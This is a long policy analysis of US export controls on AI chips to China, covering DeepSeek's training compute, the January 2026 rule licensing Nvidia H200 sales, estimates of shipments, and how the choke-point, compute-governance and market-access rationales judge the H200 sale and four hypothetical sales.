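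Comparing training runs is fairer than comparing the $5.6 million with American companies' whole budgets, as many commentators did. V3 took about a sixth as many operations to train as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and it came out 21 months later. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, they would cut it nearly sevenfold in 21 months. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek's engineers did better than this trend, but only somewhat.

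Critics of the controls took the episode as proof that scarcity makes engineers more inventive. Del Sozzo and colleagues, for instance, describe DeepSeek as an example of "countering restrictions with innovation". DeepSeek's engineers did find clever ways around the H800's slow links. But a developer with H100s doesn't need those workarounds, and nobody knows whether the same engineers would have achieved less with better chips.

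Supporters replied that the controls had not yet had a fair test, because DeepSeek was using chips that BIS had failed to restrict in time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older and that its cost was roughly in line with the trend. Nvidia, by contrast, pointed out that DeepSeek's chips had complied fully with the export rules.

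Advocates of compute governance have more reason than either side to worry about V3. Its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which was below the reporting thresholds in Europe and the United States, so a regulator who relied on those thresholds would have had no warning of it.

Supporters of the chip ban have the stronger argument about it, because a company's training on legally purchased chips is not evidence that a ban fails. But critics are right that a large gap in compute can produce a much smaller gap in model capability.

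### What Chinese companies say they lack

In July 2024, before R1 made him famous, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as Allen quotes him. Allen also cites Liang's remark that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same results, and attributes this to the H800. The H800's slow link does not seem enough to explain a gap that large, since DeepSeek reserved only about 15% of each chip's cores to manage traffic when it trained V3.

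Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, has said something similar. Wang Qi, a vice-president of its cloud business, called limited computing resources the "most severe problem" in May 2025. He expected tighter American controls to widen the gap in AI adoption in the short term. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) describes the same caution among other executives in January 2026.

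The most detailed statement came out by accident. In May 2026 Liang spoke to investors for nearly four hours, and in July a transcript spread across the Chinese internet. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, but one institutional investor has, according to *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026). *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round within days.

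Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes a version of Liang's remarks to the investors in which he said, "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," and traced every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, most of them delivered in the previous two months. This is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 a year earlier, unless it was too high or included chips that DeepSeek only rented or shared. With 20,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take nearly five months.

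Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, in Zhang's account, while Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives six to 18 for China as a whole. He also said that DeepSeek got comparable results with about a twentieth of the Americans' compute. If the compute behind leading models doubles every six months, a twentieth is

log₂(20) × 6 months ≈ 26 months

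of growth. On Liang's figures, then, DeepSeek had made up between a third and half of the delay that its lack of chips would suggest, whether through better methods or by learning from other companies' models.

Liang was asking for money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage. He had no obvious reason to praise American policy, though, and his company's earlier statements are consistent with this one. According to the minutes, however, Liang blamed lower Chinese investment as well as the restrictions. DeepSeek had just raised more than $7 billion, and he said that even if it spent all of this on computing, it could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones.

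### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing China with a China that had the same companies, money and engineers but faced no controls, which nobody can observe. The average gap of seven months on Epoch AI's index doesn't allow even a simple before-and-after comparison, because it starts in 2023, after the first rules.

Money is the most obvious other cause. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Allen expected five American companies to spend more than $450 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even if Nvidia could have sold to them freely. But Allen thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that without the controls the first cluster of a million chips would be in China.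 At the prices he gives, the chips alone would cost $25 billion to $60 billion. The Chinese state could pay that, but one can only guess whether it would have.

The controls have also never been tight for long. For most of the time Nvidia could sell China a chip designed to fit within them, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent almost any American chip abroad. The rules did not fully close off both buying and renting good American chips in any month since 2022. Stockpiles prolonged the effect of the loose periods, and smuggling offset some of the remaining restrictions. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI compute. A small gap between American and Chinese models could therefore mean either that denying China chips has little effect or that the controls never really denied it chips.

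Controls also take time to work. BIS restricted the H800 in October 2023, and 14 months later DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on H800s. Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer, because a factory has to install the machines, learn to use them and make the chips before anyone can build a cluster. The October 2022 equipment rules may only now be affecting which models Chinese companies can train.

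Because of this delay, supporters of the controls can always say that the effect is still to come, so it helps to decide in advance how to judge it. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation beside the export controls as a cause of China's recent trouble, and the change of test and the timing of new models could also explain the wider gap of late 2026. If the chip shortage is the main cause, the gap should stay wide or grow through 2027, even after DeepSeek and Moonshot release their next models. If those models bring the gap back to four months, the shortage was probably not the main cause.

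The missing comparison is easier to imagine in one case, that of EUV machines. Allen cites a report that SMIC ordered one in April 2018, before the export ban. The machine never arrived, and SMIC still uses processes based on repeated DUV exposure. A government stopped a specific sale, and no substitute existed. For chips, many more steps separate the ban from its effect. Test scores, customs records and Nvidia's accounts are measurements, and the number of chips in China is an estimate based on them. Attributing any given part of the gap in models to the controls is an inference, and people have made it with much more confidence than the data justify.

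### Solar cells and electric cars

Allen uses two other industries to argue against the common inference that China has advanced in chips because of the controls. The United States never restricted exports of the machines that make silicon solar cells, and China now dominates the production of both the cells and the machines. The Chinese company Naura is a leading domestic supplier of equipment for making both solar cells and chips. But China has come much further in solar equipment than in chipmaking equipment, which Allen says is because chipmaking machines are far harder to build.

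Tesla, an American company, helped to create its own competitors in electric cars. It made a major push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers such as the battery maker CATL. By 2024 over 95% of the parts in its Shanghai cars came from within China, according to a Chinese state newspaper. The same suppliers now serve Tesla's rivals, and the *New York Times* reported that most of Tesla's early Chinese employees had gone to work for Chinese carmakers.

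These cases refute the claims that China develops an industry only when foreigners cut it off and that selling freely keeps China dependent. As Allen notes, they do not show that controls would have slowed either industry. He warns against drawing conclusions from a few anecdotes and believes the chip controls have both helped and hindered Chinese companies at different times.

He also chose two of China's greatest successes. Airliner engines would give a different impression, because China has bought them from Western companies for decades and its own C919 airliner still flies with engines from a French-American manufacturer. This supports Allen's view that a technology's difficulty matters more than trade policy, but counts against the idea that foreign sales always train a competitor.

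Tesla built a factory in Shanghai and trained its suppliers and staff. A company that sells finished AI chips passes on much less, since a buyer doesn't learn how to make an H200 by owning one. Makers of chipmaking equipment are a closer parallel, because they install machines and train the customer's engineers. Industry sources told Allen that before October 2022 some of these companies had even done research on advanced chipmaking for Chinese clients. The Tesla comparison is therefore a better argument for restricting machines and servicing than for restricting chips.

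Del Sozzo and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from a historical case that a gap created by export controls is unlikely to last long. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery and knowledge during the industrial revolution, but the technology still reached the United States and continental Europe, and Britain abolished the restrictions in the mid-nineteenth century. That process took decades, however, and a government that expects the next five years of AI to be decisive could still want chip controls even if it accepts that all such controls eventually fail.

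## Judging the same sales by each rationale

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. He did not extend this permission to the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20. Eleven months after the announcement Nvidia stopped the shipments, although it still had American approval.

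### The terms of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented the announcement on 15 January 2026 through *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moves applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, but it doesn't itself approve any sale. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing chips.

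To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify that:

- American customers will not wait longer for any of its advanced chips because of the sale, and the sale will not take factory capacity from chips meant for them.
- The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau will be at most half of what American customers have received since its launch.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment in the United States before it leaves.
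- No military or intelligence body, weapons programme or company on the Entity List will buy the chips or use them remotely.
- The buyer screens its own customers and guards the site.
- A buyer that rents the chips out will not pass on models trained on them to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

The exporter must also list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

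Only exports from the United States qualify. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still presumes it will deny a license for a chip shipped directly from there to China. Sending the chips through the United States lets the government collect its 25% as a tariff when they enter, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. The tariff avoids the constitutional objection to the 15% share of H20 sales, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports.

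The volume limit is looser than it sounds. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. But American buyers are moving to newer chips, so the limit will soon almost stop growing. The limit also discourages Nvidia from designing another chip just for China, because a chip with no American sales would have a limit of zero. The rule's summary also says that the chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, though the amended regulation doesn't repeat this.

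The supply certificate is harder to satisfy. Nvidia's supply is already short, and its Blackwell chips are made with the same family of TSMC processes as the H200. An exporter could most easily sign the certificate for chips already in a warehouse. The certificate mentions factory capacity but not memory, although each H200 needs six stacks of HBM. A shortage of HBM would count only if it delayed an American order.

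### How many chips arrived

Chinese buyers also needed Beijing's permission, and at first Beijing blocked the imports. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Washington had meanwhile been licensing more Chinese buyers.

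By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing was now granting import licences case by case, much as BIS was doing for exports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At about 1.5 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips would need 150 megawatts.

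Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Consistent with this, Beijing let in enough chips to help its largest companies, but not enough to take many orders from Huawei.

On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, including the H200, to China. BIS had released its remote-access rule only days before. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in China in the quarter to October. Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*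 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

Nvidia reports revenue rather than numbers of chips, so the total is an estimate. At $25,000 to $35,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy between 69,000 and 96,000. The previous quarter's sales, worth less than $0.9 billion, would add at most 36,000. By December 2026, China had probably received between 70,000 and 130,000 H200s, nearly all of them since July. Some may still be in Hong Kong without power.

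### The choke-point case against selling

Supporters of denial ask whether China could get the same computing power without the sale. The number they need is what the sale adds to the chips China can make, smuggle or rent. Take 100,000 H200s, the reported allowance for one company:

100,000 × 15,824 ≈ 1.6 billion TPP

1.6 billion ÷ 12 million ≈ 130

One company could therefore own about 130 times as much computing power in China as a single foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence under the November 2026 rule. Dividing the TPP by 16 gives 9.9 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations a second. Over 90 days, at 40% of peak speed, the cluster could perform

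9.9 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 13 times Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3, but only about a thirteenth of what a leading American run might use at the end of 2026 if the compute for such runs has kept doubling every six months.

The sale looks smaller compared with the computing power Chinese companies already have. Based on Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, they had the equivalent of about 1.66 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 100,000 more would add 6%. The 500,000 chips in the earlier example would add 30%.

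The comparison with Huawei matters most, and its result depends on whether one compares the chips' listed specifications or their performance in real use. The H200 and the Ascend 910C have nearly equal specifications, so by that measure Huawei's planned output of 600,000 chips in 2026 would far exceed the sale. For real use, scaling down Cunningham's estimates for the GB300 suggests that 100,000 H200s would replace roughly 350,000 to 440,000 Ascends in training, or 130,000 to 220,000 in inference. Even the lower training figure exceeds the 250,000 chips that SemiAnalysis expected China to have enough memory to make.

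Memory strengthens the case for refusing. The same 100,000 H200s contain 600,000 stacks of HBM, nearly a third of what SemiAnalysis expected China's main producer to make that year. As with the H20, China may buy this memory attached to a processor but not separately.

On these figures, the choke-point rationale supports refusing the sales. That would change if Huawei could fill the same order with chips that trained models about as well, because a refusal would then mostly send customers to Huawei. The case for refusal would also be weaker if licensed chips replaced smuggled ones. The November rule strengthens it, because a Chinese company that can no longer easily rent chips abroad gains more from owning them at home.

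### What compute governance would require

Someone who wants to govern AI training would ask where the chips are, who is using them, and whether anyone could stop a dangerous training run. Two useful measures would be the share of the chips that an inspector could find and match to a user, and the size of the largest run that could go unreported.

The January rule does fairly well before delivery. BIS learns the buyer's name, the number of chips and the intended remote users, none of which it learns when chips are smuggled. Every shipment also passes through an American laboratory. That would be a convenient place to record each chip's identity and switch on a location check, but the laboratory only has to confirm that the chips perform no better than the exporter claimed.

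BIS has much less information after delivery. It says it will confirm the certificates by "any methods it deems appropriate", but an inspector can't enter a data centre in Shanghai without China's consent. The buyer doesn't have to report its training runs. The chips allowed to a single company could perform three times the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and foreign regulators might not learn of it.

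The condition on transferring models comes closest to regulating AI itself. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Read literally, the condition would require those that trained on rented H200s to get BIS's agreement first, since anyone might download the weights. But it applies only when the buyer rents the chips out, so Tencent could train a model on its own H200s and publish it freely.

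The verdict under compute governance is to refuse the sale for now, and to allow it if China accepts location checks and its developers report their largest runs. The same verdict would apply to a buyer in any country that kept its clusters closed to inspectors. It could change without any agreement if the realistic alternative to a licensed H200 were a smuggled one, because it is better to know who owns a chip. If the alternative were a Huawei chip, neither option would be much better than the other, since outsiders can't easily count either kind.

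### What market access gained

Supporters of market access judge a sale by whether it leaves American companies with more money and more users than they would have without it. They need to know how much of the revenue is additional, how many orders Huawei loses and how many programmers stay with CUDA. Technopolis News reports that in April 2026 Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

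Licensed sales to China have brought in modest sums so far. They earned Nvidia $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, or 2.2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. If Nvidia spent its usual 7.5% of revenue on research, those sales would pay for $180 million of it, or less if the chips were diverted from other customers. The government's 25% tariff might have raised about $600 million, if it applied to the full sale price, and it makes the H200 less attractive relative to a Huawei chip.

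Huawei probably lost few orders, because memory supply limited how many chips it could finish. The argument about programmers is stronger, because ByteDance and Tencent employ many of them, and every cluster of H200s gives the two companies a reason to keep their code working on CUDA. But Beijing decides how many chips come in, and it is unlikely to let in enough to undo its own plans.

This rationale still favors selling, because it counts even a small gain. A supporter would probably drop the tariff and keep the rule that American customers come first, which is close to what Huang proposes. The case for selling would be much stronger if Beijing stopped restricting imports and Nvidia had chips to spare. Without those two changes, refusing to sell costs American companies very little.

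### Where the terms come from

BIS explains the conditions partly as a way to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That aim is far weaker than Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead, and it is compatible with the other two rationales.

| Term | Rationale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | Market access | Beijing can still refuse the chips |
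| Ceiling on TPP and memory speed | Choke point | Allows chips that beat Huawei's in real use |
| Half the American volume | Choke point, in its older form of a fixed lead | Could still allow hundreds of thousands of chips |
| No delay for American customers | Choke point and Huang's second principle | Doesn't mention memory |
| Testing in the United States | Choke point | Checks speed, not location |
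| Customer checks and lists of remote users | Methods of compute governance, used for denial | Hard to verify inside China |
| Limits on passing on models | Methods of compute governance, used for denial | Covers only rented chips |
| 25% tariff | None of the three | Raises the price of an American chip |

The rules produce some odd results. Under the January text, a Chinese company could get a licence to own H200s in Shanghai, but BIS would presume denial if it wanted to own them in Johor. If the company rented them in Johor instead, BIS would again review the application case by case, under the November rule. Supporters of denial or compute governance would prefer the chips to be in Johor, where Washington can cut off further supplies and inspectors have some chance of getting in.

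### Four more sales

The next table applies the same questions to four other decisions, with the H200 for comparison. All quantities except the H200 allowance are invented.

| Sale | Choke point | Compute governance | Market access | Fact most likely to change a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H200s for a company in China | Refuse | Refuse without location checks and reporting | Sell | Whether Huawei could fill the order |
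| A new light source for an immersion DUV machine in China | Refuse if the factory makes advanced chips | Refuse unless someone can count the chips it makes | Supply | Whether a Chinese light source works as well |
| 5,000 H100s in Malaysia, rented to a Chinese company | Refuse | Allow, with reporting | Allow | Whether the operator knows the real user |
| 500,000 B200s for a state-owned company in the Gulf | Allow if almost none serve China | Allow, with inspection and reporting | Sell | How many chips leave or go to hidden users |
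| 100,000 B200s for an American laboratory | Allow | Allow, with audits and a way to stop a run | Sell | How dangerous the model could be |

**The spare part.** A DUV machine can't print chips without a working light source, so refusing to sell this one part can stop a machine that a Chinese factory can't yet replace. Under the denial rationale, the verdict depends on what the factory makes. If it makes 7 nm processors for Huawei, selling the part adds directly to China's supply of AI chips. If it makes chips for washing machines, refusing the sale mostly harms people who have nothing to do with AI, although the owner might later move the machine to a factory that makes AI chips.

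Compute governance leads to much the same answer, but its reason is that the factory's AI chips would not appear in any registry that outsiders can read. Market access supporters are divided. A toolmaker wants the income from repairs, but Khan and Flynn's plan to keep China buying American chips only works if China can't make its own. The MATCH Act would require a licence for the repair. If Beijing RSLaser can supply a good substitute, refusing the repair achieves little and helps a Chinese competitor.

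The 5,000 H100s rented in Malaysia have a combined TPP of about 79 million, six to seven times the November limit. A supporter of denial would see renting them as nearly as good for the Chinese company as owning them. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, and an export lawyer it cites thinks this may have happened in data centres outside China. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott said such remote use "cannot be tolerated", according to Hendrix's transcript.

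Compute governance leads to nearly the opposite conclusion, because the operator can see how many chips its customer is using and can disconnect them the same day. Supporters of compute governance would rather have a Chinese developer train in Johor under a reporting requirement than on its own chips in Inner Mongolia.

Much more money depends on this case than on the H200. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. Licensed sales to China at their autumn pace would have brought in less than $10 billion. Kress expects orders for newer chips to make up for the loss. If she is right, Nvidia will lose some customers but little income. Malaysian operators that want to keep their Chinese customers might turn to other chipmakers.

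All three answers assume that the operator knows whom it is serving. If the tenant is a shell company that hides a military laboratory, a supporter of compute governance would refuse as well.

Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule restored licence requirements for several groups of countries. The Gulf states are among them. The exemption for American companies covers only the five added countries, so Microsoft would seem to need a licence for a data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

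Losing even a tiny fraction of the chips in this sale would worry a supporter of denial. The November limit of 12 million TPP equals about 330 B200s, or fewer than one in a thousand of the 500,000. If one chip in a hundred went missing, the 5,000 lost chips would have 15 times that much computing power. An inspector would probably detect that loss by checking 300 chips at random. Detecting a loss of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 checks, which is still practical at a single site. Finding a hidden Chinese tenant is harder, because every chip would be in its place.

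Of the three rationales, only compute governance would require the buyer to report its training runs like anyone else, because a state-owned company with 500,000 B200s could train a leading model of its own. The case for market access is strongest here because the buyer is rich, Beijing can't block the sale, and Huawei could compete for later orders once it has chips to export.

**The American laboratory.** Export law does not restrict a cluster in Texas. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 B200s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days, so under compute governance this is probably the most urgent of the five cases. A supporter of compute governance would want advance notice of the run, an independent audit and some way to stop it. A supporter of denial would see the same cluster as the purpose of the whole policy and worry mainly that someone will steal or distil the finished model. If the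 laboratory's security is poor, the denial argument for limiting it becomes surprisingly strong, because the model could reach China even if no chips are exported.

### Agreement and conflict

Supporters of the three rationales come closest to agreeing on the Gulf sale. Good evidence of where the chips are and who uses them would satisfy supporters of denial and sellers who want permission to sell more, and it would meet most of the requirements of compute governance. All three groups also more or less agree that a smuggled chip is worse than a licensed one.

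The rationales conflict most sharply over the Malaysian rental and the American laboratory in Texas, and better evidence would not settle either dispute. A complete and accurate record of the Chinese company's training in Malaysia would reassure someone who fears uncontrolled AI, but it would confirm the fears of someone who wants China to fall behind. The dispute over the Texas laboratory is about whether an American company should face limits at all.

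The dispute over the H200 is more about facts. If independent tests showed that Huawei's chips trained large models nearly as well as the H200, and Huawei could make several hundred thousand of them a year, supporters of denial would have much less reason to oppose the sale. If the tests did not show this, supporters of market access would still have to explain what the United States gains from a sale that brings in about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and gives one Chinese company enough computing power for 13 models like Kimi K3 every three months.
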